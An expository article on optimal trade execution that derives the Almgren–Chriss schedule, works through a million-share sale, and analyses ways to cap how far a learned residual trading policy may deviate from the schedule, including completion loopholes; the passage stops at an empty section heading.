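# Limiting how far a learned trading policy may depart from the Almgren–Chriss schedule

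## A large order, a planned schedule and a learned correction

Optimal execution is the area of mathematical finance concerned with how to buy or sell a large quantity of a security. The investor has already decided what to trade and must choose how to spread the trading over time. One standard method is the Almgren–Chriss schedule, which sets the number of shares to trade in each period before trading starts. The mathematicians Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss developed it in the late 1990s. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning systems to make these decisions during trading, using current market data. Some of these systems adjust a schedule instead of replacing it. A firm can cap the size of the adjustments to try to limit the damage if the system is badly trained or malfunctions. Whether the cap succeeds depends on how markets behave as well as on how the software works.

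### Selling a million shares

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, work through the case of a holder of one million shares who must sell them all within five trading days. The stock trades at $50, so the holding is worth $50 million, and on a typical day the whole market trades five million shares. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller asks, is an eighth of a dollar. (American stocks still traded in fractions then.)

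The holder could sell everything on the first day. That would be a fifth of a normal day's volume, and only a limited number of buyers will pay $50. Once the seller has filled their bids, the remaining buyers offer progressively less. Almgren and Chriss assume a price concession of one spread for every 1% of daily volume, or $2.50 a share on a sale of this size. With half a spread added for the fixed cost of dealing, the sale brings in about $2.56 million less than the $50 million the shares were worth at the start.

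That difference is the implementation shortfall, which is the value of the order at the price when trading began minus what the sale brought in. The economist André Perold named it in 1988. Traders usually quote it in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. One basis point of this order is $5,000, so the one-day sale costs a little over 510 basis points. The shortfall includes the effect of every price change during the sale, so it can be small because the trading was skilful or because the market happened to rise that week.

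The $2.50 is temporary impact, a price concession on the current trade only. In the model, buyers have returned by the next period, so the concession disappears. Permanent impact is the lasting price change that trading causes. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report by central bankers on currency trading, gives two reasons why orders move prices. An order uses up the offers on the other side of the market, and it carries information. Someone selling a million shares may know something, so other traders lower their bids and keep them low. In the example, every 500,000 shares sold lowers the price by a further 12.5 cents for the rest of the sale. Selling 200,000 shares therefore lowers the price of each remaining share by five cents.

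Selling slowly costs much less on average. If the holder sells 200,000 shares a day, the participation rate (a trader's share of market volume over a period) is only 4%. The expected shortfall, including the spread and both kinds of impact, drops to about $660,000, or roughly 130 basis points.

But in the example, the price typically rises or falls by 95 cents a day over the five days. After the first day's sale, 800,000 shares remain, and one typical daily move changes their value by $760,000, more than the expected cost of the entire sale. Over the full five days, the standard deviation of the shortfall is a little over $1 million. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the holder receives more than $50 million about one time in four and loses more than $1.7 million about one time in six. Timing risk is the variance of the shortfall caused by price moves while shares are still unsold.

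So the holder must choose between a high cost known in advance and a lower average cost with a wide spread of outcomes. The Almgren–Chriss schedule is a compromise between the two. It sells more in the early periods than in the later ones, and the more the holder dislikes risk, the more it sells early. The next section derives the formula.

BIS adds certainty of completion as an aim and describes the three-way conflict as a trilemma. A seller who waits for good prices keeps impact low but may reach the deadline with shares unsold. For a fund that must raise cash by Friday, that can be worse than a poor price. The holder in the example must trade the whole order by the deadline, a requirement called a completion constraint.

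### The schedules that traders use

Most desks use something simpler than the Almgren–Chriss formula. Strictly, TWAP and VWAP are benchmarks, the time-weighted and volume-weighted average prices over some period, but traders also use the names for schedules that aim to match them. A TWAP schedule trades the same amount in each interval, as in the sale of 200,000 shares a day. A VWAP schedule trades in proportion to expected market volume. If a tenth of the day's trading usually takes place in the last half hour, the schedule trades a tenth of the order's shares for that day then. A percentage-of-volume algorithm holds its participation rate steady against actual volume, so it may not finish the order in a quiet market.

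In The TRADE's *Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026), a trade magazine's poll of hedge funds, 83% of respondents used VWAP algorithms, 69% used percentage-of-volume algorithms and 47% used TWAP. 43% used algorithms that target the implementation shortfall of a single stock, which are the closest relatives of the Almgren–Chriss schedule. According to *RL-Exec* (2025), a paper on selling bitcoin with a learned agent, desks keep using TWAP and VWAP because they are robust and can handle large orders, but their weakness is that neither depends on the current state of the market. If a large buyer arrives at eleven o'clock, for example, a TWAP schedule still sells only the amount already planned for that time.

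Commercial algorithms are already commonly allowed to depart from a schedule within limits. BIS describes TWAP algorithms that may run ahead of or behind the plan within bounds that the user sets. At each step, perhaps once a second, the program compares its progress with the schedule. If it is ahead, it may do nothing. If it is level, it posts small orders at the best available selling price and waits for a buyer. If it is behind, it accepts worse prices to catch up, and it trades more aggressively as the end approaches so that the order is completed on time. Using a learned rule to set the pace within those bounds is newer.

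### What a learned policy is

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current situation. A schedule is the simplest kind, since its action depends only on the time. Almgren and Chriss call such strategies static, and call strategies dynamic if they use everything known up to the present. They treat their own static schedule as a benchmark for judging dynamic strategies, but concede that deciding every trade in advance "calls for critical examination", because information keeps arriving during trading.

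Reinforcement learning searches for a good dynamic policy by trial and error. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026) describes how this works for execution. At each step the policy receives a state, a description of the situation that might include the shares left, the time left, the spread, and recent volume and volatility. It returns an action, which determines how much to trade in the next step. A simulated market then produces a new state and a reward, which is higher when trading costs are lower. The simulation repeats these steps until the order is complete, for thousands of orders, and training shifts the policy toward actions that led to a higher total reward. Training uses the total because heavy selling in one minute can lower the price in the minutes that follow.

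Nobody knows the correct trade for each situation, and training doesn't require anyone to label it. The program learns by exploration, discovering good actions only by trying many bad ones. That would be expensive with real money, so training happens in simulation, and the policy's quality depends on how closely the simulation resembles a market. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An engineer who inspects those parameters learns little about what the network will output in a market unlike the simulated one. Good test results are evidence of how the policy performs in conditions similar to the test, but large losses tend to come in other conditions.

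### Correcting a formula instead of replacing it

A network can set the entire allocation of an order with no underlying schedule, as the learned policy does in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025). The alternative is a residual policy, a learned rule that outputs a correction to the baseline's action. The baseline is the trusted schedule or controller from which one measures the deviation. If the schedule calls for selling 200,000 shares today and the residual policy outputs minus 10%, the trader sells 180,000 and has 20,000 more to sell later in the week.

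The method comes from control engineering and robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces it to feedback error learning, a 1988 technique. *REFINEPPO* (2026) gives the current form, in which a fixed controller supplies an action and the learned policy typically adds a correction to it. The method is attractive partly because it makes the learning problem smaller. *Residual MPC* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, starts from the general observation that when the right output is close to the input, a neural network can train faster and more accurately if it has to supply only the difference.

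Learning a correction to a base controller also makes exploration easier. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) explains that the program no longer has to search far from what the base controller already does, and that the combination can perform better than either the controller alone or a policy trained from scratch. For the first million steps of training, the researchers held the correction at zero, which made the combined policy identical to the base controller, and used those steps only to estimate how well that controller performed.

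De Witt and Pakkanen apply the arrangement to trading. Their baseline is a VWAP schedule, and each minute the agent multiplies the scheduled participation rate by one of nine factors, from zero to two. They chose to adjust a schedule because the agent then has few actions to choose from but can still use a detailed description of the market. They also saw immediate large-scale uses for a better scheduler. Adding the correction would be a modest change for a desk that already runs VWAP.

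A policy that can double the scheduled pace or pause entirely has a lot of freedom. A firm that trusts the network less can set a tighter deviation limit, δ, which is the largest correction allowed as a share of the scheduled trade. With δ = 0.2 and 200,000 shares scheduled, the policy can sell anything from 160,000 to 240,000. Policy Decorator, a robotics method, also caps the size of the learned correction.

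### The safety argument

Such a limit is meant to make the learned part safe without anyone having to understand it. The full argument has four premises.

1. The baseline is acceptable on its own. A trader who followed the schedule exactly could live with the results.
2. The policy cannot leave the limit. Whatever the network outputs, the trades that reach the market stay within δ of the schedule.
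3. Staying within the limit bounds the harm. A small deviation in the number of shares means a small additional loss.
4. The freedom left is worth having. Within the limit, the policy can save enough to justify its cost and the remaining risk.

If the first three premises hold, even the worst possible policy would do little more damage than the schedule alone, regardless of how the network was trained, how accurate it is or whether an attacker has tampered with it. The fourth premise gives a reason to use the policy at all. The sections below examine each premise, and all of them are less secure than they first look.

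Whether the schedule is acceptable depends on estimates of volatility and impact made before trading began. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that the temporary impact coefficient is hard to estimate and that unexpected news can make any planned strategy wrong partway through. If the company announces heavy losses on the third day, a policy that can depart only slightly from the schedule must keep selling at close to the planned pace, even if the network has correctly detected the change.

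One line of code can cut off any trade beyond the limit, but the policy can still reach the last day with more shares than the limit lets it sell. Suppose it sells 20% less than an even schedule on each of the first four days, as δ = 0.2 permits. It has then sold 640,000 shares and has 360,000 left for the last day, 80% more than the schedule had planned. The trader must either miss the deadline or break the limit with a clean-up trade, a forced final trade of whatever the policy has left unsold. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a policy with a better average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order that was meant to reduce risk. It also calls for hard controls on completion and price. Engineers in other fields add a monitor that can hand control back to a trusted fallback, a design that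 a later section covers.

Most of the mathematics is needed to get from limited trades to limited harm. The limit applies to shares, but the trader's loss is in dollars, so it also depends on the price. In the same example, the policy leaves 160,000 more shares unsold before the last day than the schedule would have. A typical day's price move changes the value of those extra shares by about $150,000, and the limit does not prevent larger moves.

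The remaining freedom is worth having only if it makes or saves money, and Almgren and Chriss already expected that reacting to short-term price patterns would add little on a large order. The choice of δ makes its value harder to judge, because a limit of 1% would make almost any policy harmless but, on this order, would let it depart from the schedule by only 2,000 shares a day in either direction.

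## How the Almgren–Chriss schedule is derived

The derivation starts with a model of the share price, under which the shortfall of any schedule is a random quantity. It then derives the shortfall's mean and variance from the model and uses calculus to find the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of the two.

### The price model

A trader holds X shares and must sell them by time T. Almgren and Chriss divide this time into N periods of length τ. The trader has xₖ shares left after period k, having sold nₖ = xₖ₋₁ − xₖ during that period. The plan starts with x₀ = X, and the completion constraint requires that no shares remain after period N.

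The market price S changes in each period according to

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + σ√τ ξₖ − γnₖ

Here σ is the volatility, the typical price move in dollars over one day, and ξₖ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The ξₖ are independent, so past price moves don't help predict the next one. The last term is permanent impact, which lowers the price by γ dollars for each share sold.

The trader sells at a slightly worse price than the market price:

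price received = Sₖ₋₁ − ε − ηnₖ/τ

The constant ε covers fixed costs, such as half the bid-ask spread. The last term is temporary impact, which grows in proportion to the speed of selling.

These two lines contain most of the model's assumptions. The trader has no view on whether the price will rise or fall, and knows σ, γ and η in advance. Random price moves have a constant size in dollars, not percent, a difference that Almgren and Chriss consider negligible over a few days. They have less confidence in the linear formula for temporary impact, and a later section covers nonlinear impact.

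### Expected cost and variance

Multiplying each sale by the price received, adding up, and subtracting the result from the starting value XS₀ gives the shortfall:

shortfall = γ Σ nₖxₖ + Σ nₖ(ε + ηnₖ/τ) − σ√τ Σ ξₖxₖ

The first sum is the value that the unsold shares lose because of each sale. The second is the price concession on the shares being sold. The third is the effect of each random price move on the value of the shares held at that moment.

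The random moves average to zero, so the third sum contributes nothing to the expected shortfall E. A little algebra also simplifies the first sum, because Σ nₖxₖ equals ½X² − ½Σ nₖ² for any schedule that ends at zero. The result is

E = ½γX² + εX + (η′/τ) Σ nₖ², where η′ = η − ½γτ

The first two terms are the same for every schedule that only sells, so only the sum of squared trades depends on the schedule. With linear permanent impact, a trader cannot avoid the cost of that impact by changing the timing of trades.

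The variance V comes entirely from the third sum. Since the moves are independent, their variances add:

V = σ²τ Σ xₖ²

The trader minimises E + λV. After dropping the two constant terms, what remains is the schedule-dependent cost:

U = (η′/τ) Σ nₖ² + λσ²τ Σ xₖ²

For a given total, the first sum is smallest when all trades are equal, while the second is smallest when the trader sells everything at once. The risk aversion λ weights the second against the first by converting variance, which is in squared dollars, into dollars. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per dollar, a standard deviation of $1,000 counts as a cost of $1, and one of $1 million counts as $1 million.

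### Setting the derivatives to zero

The trader is free to choose every holding between the first and the last. Each holding xⱼ affects U in three places: the trade just before it, the trade just after it, and the risk term. Setting the derivative of U with respect to xⱼ to zero gives

−2(η′/τ)nⱼ + 2(η′/τ)nⱼ₊₁ + 2λσ²τxⱼ = 0

Keeping one more share until the next period saves some impact now, adds some impact later and adds some risk. At the optimum the three effects cancel. Rearranged, the condition is

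nⱼ − nⱼ₊₁ = (λσ²τ²/η′) xⱼ

Each trade is therefore larger than the next by a fixed fraction of the shares still held between them. If η′ is positive, U is strictly convex, so these conditions identify its only minimum.

Writing the trades as differences between holdings turns the condition into a difference equation, an equation that links neighbouring terms of a sequence:

xⱼ₋₁ − 2xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ = (λσ²τ²/η′) xⱼ

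Exponential functions solve it. Let tⱼ = jτ be the time at the end of period j, and try xⱼ = exp(κtⱼ) or xⱼ = exp(−κtⱼ). In both cases the left side becomes (2cosh(κτ) − 2)xⱼ, where cosh z is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). Both solutions work if κ satisfies

2cosh(κτ) − 2 = λσ²τ²/η′

One combination of the two exponentials starts at X and reaches zero at T. It uses sinh z, which is half of exp(z) − exp(−z):

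xⱼ = X sinh(κ(T − tⱼ)) / sinh(κT)

This is the Almgren–Chriss schedule. Subtracting neighbouring holdings gives the trades:

nⱼ = 2X sinh(κτ/2) cosh(κ(T − tⱼ + τ/2)) / sinh(κT)

Every trade is positive, so a seller never buys shares back along the way, and each trade is smaller than the one before.

### The time scale of a trade

When the periods are short, κ is close to √(λσ²/η). It rises with risk aversion and volatility and falls as temporary impact increases. Without a deadline, the holding would shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its earlier level in every time interval of length 1/κ. Almgren and Chriss call 1/κ the half-life of the trade, although they concede in a footnote that "e-life" would be more accurate.

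If the deadline T is many times longer than 1/κ, the trader finishes most of the selling early and the deadline hardly affects the schedule. If T is much shorter than 1/κ, there is little time to spread out the trades, and the schedule is almost the same as TWAP.

The size of the order does not appear in κ, so a trader with ten thousand shares and a trader with ten million should sell the same percentages on the same days. With linear impact, doubling the order quadruples both the impact cost and the variance, so the best balance between them does not change. Large orders are harder to sell, however, and Almgren and Chriss suggest using a higher η for them as a practical correction.

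### The million-share order

In the example from the previous section, X is one million shares, T is five days and τ is one day. The other values are σ = 0.95, η = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, γ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and λ = 10⁻⁶. These give η′ = 2.375 × 10⁻⁶, so the fraction λσ²τ²/η′ is 0.38. Each day's sale must exceed the next day's by 38% of the shares held overnight between them.

With that rule, the schedule can be worked out by hand, starting from the last day. If one unit is the number of shares sold on the last day, the holding the night before is also one unit. The fourth day's sale is therefore 1 + 0.38 × 1, or 1.38 units, and the holding before that sale is 2.38 units. The third day's sale is 1.38 + 0.38 × 2.38, or about 2.28 units. Repeating the calculation for the second and first days gives a starting position of 16.09 units. That position is one million shares, so a unit is about 62,100 shares.

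| Day | Shares sold | Shares left | Shares left under TWAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458,000 | 542,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 252,100 | 289,900 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 142,000 | 147,900 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 85,800 | 62,100 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 62,100 | 0 | 0 |

The sinh formula gives the same numbers. Since cosh κ = 1.19, κ is about 0.607 per day and 1/κ is about 1.65 days. The deadline is roughly three times that long, so the schedule falls between the two extremes.

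The schedule-dependent cost of the Almgren–Chriss schedule is about $1,088,000, made up of $724,000 of impact and a risk penalty of $364,000. For TWAP it is about $1,558,000, which is $470,000 more, with less impact ($475,000) but a much higher risk penalty ($1,083,000).

The trader shouldn't expect to receive that $470,000 in cash, because the risk penalty is a valuation, not a payment. Including the $187,500 of cost that no schedule can avoid, the expected shortfall is about $911,000 under the Almgren–Chriss schedule and $662,500 under TWAP. The Almgren–Chriss schedule therefore costs about $249,000 more on average, or 50 basis points of the order, but it reduces the standard deviation of the shortfall from about $1,041,000 to $603,000. If price moves are normally distributed, the loss that the trader has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding falls from about $2.37 million to $1.90 million.

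Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the risk aversion λ, and the example uses a cautious value. Almgren and Chriss calculate that an investor with this risk aversion who expected the stock to gain 10% a year would choose to hold only about 11,000 shares, so one who holds a million has good reason to sell quickly.

Real institutions seem to have spread their trades more evenly than the schedule in the example. *Optimal Liquidity Trading* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2005) reports on 120 institutional investors who traded the same stock in the same direction for several days in a row between 1997 and 2001. In five-day runs, the share of the total traded in the first two days exceeded the share in the last two by only 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 56 points in the example. The comparison is loose, because some of those managers may have decided each day whether to continue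 rather than starting with a fixed order. Still, it doesn't support the idea that steep schedules were common.

### The efficient frontier

Repeating the calculation for other values of λ produces a whole family of schedules. Almgren and Chriss call this family the efficient frontier, a term from portfolio theory. No fixed schedule can have a lower variance than a member of the family without having a higher expected cost. For the million-share order, part of the frontier looks like this:

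| Risk aversion λ (per dollar) | 1/κ in days | Sold on day 1 | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TWAP) | unlimited | 200,000 | $662,500 | $1,041,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 | 242,100 | $670,000 | $962,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 | 458,000 | $911,000 | $603,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 | 571,400 | $1,141,000 | $449,000 |
| Unlimited (all on day 1) | 0 | 1,000,000 | $2,562,500 | $0 |

The zero in the last row comes from dividing time into periods. The model prices the first trade before the first random price move, so a trader who sells everything on day one carries no risk, even though the selling takes a day. As the periods get shorter, the immediate sale still has zero variance, but its cost grows without limit.

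Near TWAP, reducing risk adds little to the expected cost. Moving from the first row to the second adds about $7,600 to the expected cost and removes $79,000 of standard deviation. The frontier is flat there because TWAP minimises the expected cost, so small changes to the schedule barely raise it. Almgren and Chriss conclude that anyone who dislikes risk at all should sell at least slightly faster than TWAP at the start. Further along the frontier, reducing risk costs more. Doubling λ from 10⁻⁶ adds another $229,000 to the expected cost and removes $154,000 of standard deviation.

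### Recomputing the plan midway

Suppose a trader fixes the schedule on Monday, and by Wednesday the price has fallen by $4. The trader has 289,900 shares left and three days to sell them, and decides to solve the whole problem again from this point.

With X = 289,900 and T = 3, the formula gives sales of 142,000, 85,800 and 62,100 shares, which exactly match the rest of the original plan. Almgren and Chriss prove that recomputing the schedule partway through always gives this match in their model. The fraction of the order left at any time after the midpoint is the fraction left at the midpoint multiplied by the fraction of that remainder still unsold, and the sinh terms for the midpoint cancel.

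The more general reason is that the $4 fall changes nothing that the trader can still influence. The loss so far is a fixed sum that adds equally to the total cost of every possible continuation and adds no uncertainty. Because price moves are independent, the fall does not help predict how the price will move on Thursday. The trader faces the same problem as before, with fewer shares and less time. This argument does not depend on linear impact, so the theorem holds for other impact functions too.

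The schedule is optimal only if price moves are independent of one another. If falls tended to follow falls, the moves a trader saw between Monday and Wednesday would help predict later ones, and the best plan would change. In *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Pu and Verrier (2026) study prices that follow fractional Brownian motion, a random process in which past moves are correlated with future ones, and find that the Almgren–Chriss schedule is no longer optimal. A later section estimates how much a trader can gain from such patterns.

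The trader must also keep the same λ, and the market's volatility and impact must stay the same. A trader who instead minimises the loss exceeded only one time in twenty will want a new plan halfway through, even if price changes are independent. Almgren and Chriss attribute this to the fixed confidence level, which corresponds to a different λ once part of the order has been traded.

Huberman and Stanzl reach a similar result from a different model, in which other traders' random orders also move the price. If nobody can profit by manipulating the price, a trader who may reconsider before every trade has a single best plan. The trades in that plan do not depend on past price shocks, and they shrink over time if the impact of a trade stays constant.

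The theorem implies that if the model were exactly right and the trader kept the same objective throughout, watching the price would never give a learned policy a reason to depart from the Almgren–Chriss schedule.

### Rules that react to the price

The schedule is thus the best list of trades that a trader can fix in advance, and a trader who recalculates every day would also end up following it. A trader can instead set a rule at the start for how to react to each possible price, and then follow it without reconsidering. *Mean-Variance Optimal Adaptive Execution* (Lorenz and Almgren, 2011) shows that such rules can beat the schedule, even when price moves are independent, if the trader judges mean and variance only from the starting point.

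The earlier *Adaptive Arrival Price* (Almgren and Lorenz, 2006) explains why with an example of two bets. Bet A pays either 0 or 6 with equal probability, and bet B always pays 1. A player bets twice, choosing A or B each time, and values the total as its mean minus one ninth of its variance. Choosing A twice gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 18, for a value of 4, and no other sequence fixed in advance has a higher value.

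Now suppose the player commits to a rule: bet on A first, then take B after a win and A again after a loss. The possible totals are 0, 6, 7 and 7, all equally likely. The mean falls to 5, but the variance falls to 8.5, so the value rises to about 4.06. The rule works because it makes the second result partly offset the first. The player has to stick to it, though, because after a win the 6 is already won, and a player who reconsiders then will prefer A.

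In trading, slow selling corresponds to bet A and fast selling to bet B. The seller speeds up if the price rises early on, spending some of the gain on impact, and slows down if the price falls, saving on impact. Early gains therefore come with higher costs later, and the total varies less. The benefit vanishes for very small orders and grows with order size, measured as the impact of selling at an even pace divided by the typical price move over the same time. In the million-share example, this ratio is a little over 0.2.

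Lorenz and Almgren tested the idea on 100,000 simulated price paths with a ratio of 0.15, comparing four fixed schedules with reactive rules of the same variance. The reactive rules reduced the expected cost from 1.68 to 1.52 times the cost of TWAP for the slowest schedule, and from 13.0 to 7.1 times for the fastest.

Their figures don't fully support their description of all the reactive results as strictly preferable, with a lower probability of high costs. For the least hurried schedule, the cost that was exceeded one time in a thousand was 10.2 times the TWAP average under the reactive rule and 9.2 times under the fixed schedule. For the second schedule, the reactive rule also did worse than the fixed schedule in the worst 1% of outcomes. The million-share schedule, with an impact cost 1.52 times that of TWAP, is closest to the least hurried one. A seller who slows down after a fall keeps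 more shares exposed to the next one, so the worst outcomes can be worse even when the variance is the same.

Variance is also a flawed measure of risk because it counts unusually good results as harmful. A trader who minimises it may want to throw money away after a lucky start. Lorenz and Almgren's method permits this, although they found the effect was tiny with many trading periods.

Some firms do have a reason to judge from the start. Brokers send clients the average and standard deviation of the shortfall over many orders, and Almgren and Lorenz point out that a reactive rule would improve those figures. But Almgren and Lorenz advise against using one without extensive tests, because if prices have momentum on even a small fraction of orders, slowing down after a loss can cost far more on those orders than the rule saves on the others.

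### When no reaction can help

A utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money, can also describe a dislike of risk. With exponential utility, the value of receiving R dollars is −exp(−αR), where α is a positive constant. An investor with this utility is equally cautious after a gain and after a loss.

If price moves are normally distributed, so are the proceeds of any fixed schedule, and the expected utility depends only on their mean and variance. Maximising it is the same as minimising E + (α/2)V, the Almgren–Chriss objective with λ = α/2. The example's λ of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to α = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

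*Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors* (Schied and Schöneborn, 2008) proves that, in continuous trading, a fixed schedule gives the highest expected exponential utility among all strategies, including those that react to the price. With linear impact and no expected price trend, this schedule has the sinh form. The reactive strategy that scores better on mean and variance gives an investor with exponential utility a lower expected utility than the fixed schedule does.

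Schoeneborn's dissertation proves, for trading at discrete times, that a trader with exponential utility has no reason to react to early gains or losses. An early gain of G dollars multiplies the utility of every possible continuation by the same factor, exp(−αG), so it cannot change which continuation is best. This holds for independent price moves whatever their distribution. If they aren't normally distributed, however, the best fixed schedule may differ from the Almgren–Chriss formula, because more than the mean and variance then matters.

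With other utility functions, the investor should react to price changes. For orders split into three trades, the dissertation shows that an investor who becomes more tolerant of risk as wealth grows should sell more slowly after the price rises, while one who becomes less tolerant should sell faster.

Forsyth, Kennedy and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Trade Execution*, measure risk by quadratic variation, the sum of squared fluctuations in the position's value throughout the sale, instead of by the variance of the final result. When price moves are of constant size in dollars, the exact solution is still the Almgren–Chriss schedule.

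Garcin and colleagues trained a neural network to maximise exponential utility, using the current price and a forecast built from past moves as inputs. When they simulated independent price moves, the network's policy recovered the Almgren–Chriss schedule, so the experiment provides a check on the derivation.

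## Ways to measure and limit a deviation from the schedule

A firm that wants to keep a learned policy within 20% of the Almgren–Chriss schedule must decide what the 20% applies to. The limit could apply to the size of each trade, the fraction of the remaining shares that the policy sells, or the number of shares still unsold. This choice determines how much small deviations can add up.

### Four kinds of limit

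As before, nₖ is the number of shares that the schedule sells in period k and xₖ is the number it leaves. For the policy, the corresponding numbers are mₖ and yₖ. The last column of the table applies each limit to the second day of the million-share order. The policy sold 420,000 shares on the first day, so it has 580,000 left, whereas the schedule leaves 542,000. The deviation limit δ is 0.2, the band is 50,000 shares wide on each side, and the cap is 10% of a daily volume of five million shares.

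| Limit | Rule | Allowed sale on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade limit | mₖ is within δ of nₖ | 201,700 to 302,500 |
| Fraction limit | mₖ/yₖ₋₁ is within δ of nₖ/xₖ₋₁ | 215,800 to 323,700 |
| Holdings band | yₖ is within a set number of shares of xₖ | 240,100 to 340,100 |
| Participation cap | mₖ is at most a set share of market volume | 0 to 500,000 |

The trade limit is always relative to the original schedule, even when the policy has fallen far behind it. *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss framework for optimal trade execution* (Hendricks and Wilcox, 2014) uses a loose version of this limit. Its agent multiplies each scheduled trade by a factor β, which it picks from nine values between 0 and 2, so a trade can differ from the scheduled one by up to 100% (δ = 1).

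The fraction limit depends on how many shares the policy still holds. The schedule sells 46.5% of the remaining shares on the second day, so a policy with more shares left may sell more. This is consistent with the Almgren–Chriss formula, because a trader who recomputed the schedule on the second morning with 580,000 shares left would also sell 46.5% of them.

A holdings band directly limits how many extra shares are exposed to price moves, but it limits the speed of trading only loosely. If the policy sells every minute of a 390-minute day, the schedule averages about 1,200 shares a minute on the first day, but a policy 50,000 shares behind could sell about 101,000 in one minute and still be inside the band. Late in the sale the band may permit buying, so the firm has to forbid that separately. The bounded TWAP algorithms that BIS describes use this kind of band.

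A participation cap is useful for limiting price impact, but it does little to limit deviation because it is defined without reference to the schedule. With the 10% cap, the policy could sell nothing for three days and then 500,000 shares on each of the last two. A stricter cap can rule out the schedule itself. A cap of 5% of volume allows sales of at most 250,000 shares a day, and the schedule exceeds that on both of the first two days.

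*TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026), a paper on selling stocks with a learned agent, combines per-step participation caps with a rule that liquidates any remaining shares at the end. The Almgren–Chriss model influences the agent through the simulated prices and the reward, which is the percentage by which each step reduces the model's cost-plus-risk figure for the shares still held. None of this keeps the agent's trades close to the Almgren–Chriss schedule.

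### How small deviations add up

Suppose a policy under the fraction limit always trades 20% too slowly, and the baseline is TWAP with very short periods. Let s be the fraction of the time left and y the fraction of the order unsold. TWAP sells the remaining shares at a rate of 1/s, so the slow policy sells them at 0.8/s. This gives the equation

dy/ds = 0.8y/s

The solution that starts with the whole order unsold is y = s^0.8. Under TWAP the unsold fraction is s, so the policy is behind by s^0.8 − s. This gap is largest at s = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, where its derivative is zero. The policy then has 41.0% of the order left instead of 32.8%, so it is behind by 8.2% of the order. A policy that always trades 20% too fast is ahead by at most 6.7% of the order.

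The gap closes again because the policy sells a fraction of its actual holdings, including the extra shares. But the excess keeps growing as a proportion of the planned holdings. With 1% of the time left, the slow policy has 2.5% of the order unsold, which is 2.5 times the planned amount.

The same maximum applies to the Almgren–Chriss schedule when periods are short. If the schedule has a fraction u of the order left, the slow policy has u^0.8 left, because its holding always shrinks at 80% of the schedule's percentage rate. For a general δ below 1, the largest gap is δ(1 − δ)^((1−δ)/δ) of the order, which is about 0.37δ when δ is small. Longer periods allow a somewhat larger gap because the policy responds to the extra shares less often. In the five-day example, a policy that is always 20% too slow is behind the schedule by 10.8% of the order after the second day.

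The trade limit does not correct for earlier delays. A policy that always sells 20% less than scheduled falls behind by 20% of the total scheduled so far. After four days of the million-share sale, it is about 187,600 shares behind.

### Completion and the clean-up loophole

That policy starts the last day with 249,700 shares instead of 62,100, but the trade limit allows it to sell only 74,500, which leaves 175,200 unsold. The firm can either require the policy to finish selling within the limit or permit a clean-up trade that exceeds the limit.

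To finish within the limit, the program has to look ahead. After period k the schedule has xₖ shares left to sell, so the policy can sell between (1 − δ)xₖ and (1 + δ)xₖ in the remaining periods. Its holding must therefore satisfy

|yₖ − xₖ| ≤ δxₖ

In each period, the program allows only trades that respect the trade limit and leave the holding in this range. If the holding was in range before, at least one such trade exists. In the last period xₖ is zero, so the policy has to sell everything it has left, and the range for the previous period keeps this sale within the limit.

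Early in the sale, the trade limit is the stricter condition, because the policy can't fall behind by more than δ times what the schedule has already sold. Together, the two conditions keep the gap between the policy and the schedule to at most δ/2 of the whole order at all times, or 10% when δ = 0.2.

This guarantee limits the policy's freedom. If the policy sells 20% less than scheduled on the first day, it must sell at least 285,700 shares on the second, 13% more than scheduled. If it sells only that minimum, it must exceed the schedule by the full 20% on every remaining day, even if the network predicts that waiting would be better.

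The next table shows the most shares that a policy can have left after each day with δ = 0.2.

| After day | Schedule | Trade limit, completion within it | Fraction limit | Trade limit, clean-up allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542,000 | 633,600 | 633,600 | 633,600 |
| 2 | 289,900 | 347,900 | 397,800 | 431,900 |
| 3 | 147,900 | 177,500 | 241,900 | 318,300 |
| 4 | 62,100 | 74,500 | 129,700 | 249,700 |

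The fraction limit guarantees completion if the program also requires the policy to sell all remaining shares in the last period. The schedule does the same, so this requirement causes no deviation from the scheduled fraction. The final trade can still be more than twice the planned size.

If the limit doesn't apply to the final clean-up trade, splitting the order into shorter periods lets that trade grow larger relative to its scheduled size. In a TWAP order of 390 one-minute trades, a policy that sells 20% less than scheduled in every minute before the last has about 20% of the order left to sell in the last minute, nearly 79 times the scheduled trade.

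If the policy may also trade nothing, the limit doesn't prevent it from leaving the entire order to the last period. In Hendricks and Wilcox's design, the agent can choose β = 0 in every period, and the program then sends a market order, which trades immediately at the best available prices, for all the remaining shares. Every choice obeys the limit, but the policy has ignored the schedule. The cost of the final order counts in the agent's reward, so training discourages this behaviour but doesn't rule it out. A fraction limit with δ = 1 also allows it.

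A participation cap can conflict with completing the order even if the policy trades sensibly. Suppose 400,000 shares remain to be sold on the last day under the 10% cap, and market volume falls from five million shares to three million. The cap now allows only 300,000, so the firm must leave 100,000 shares unsold or exceed the cap.

### Hard limits and penalties

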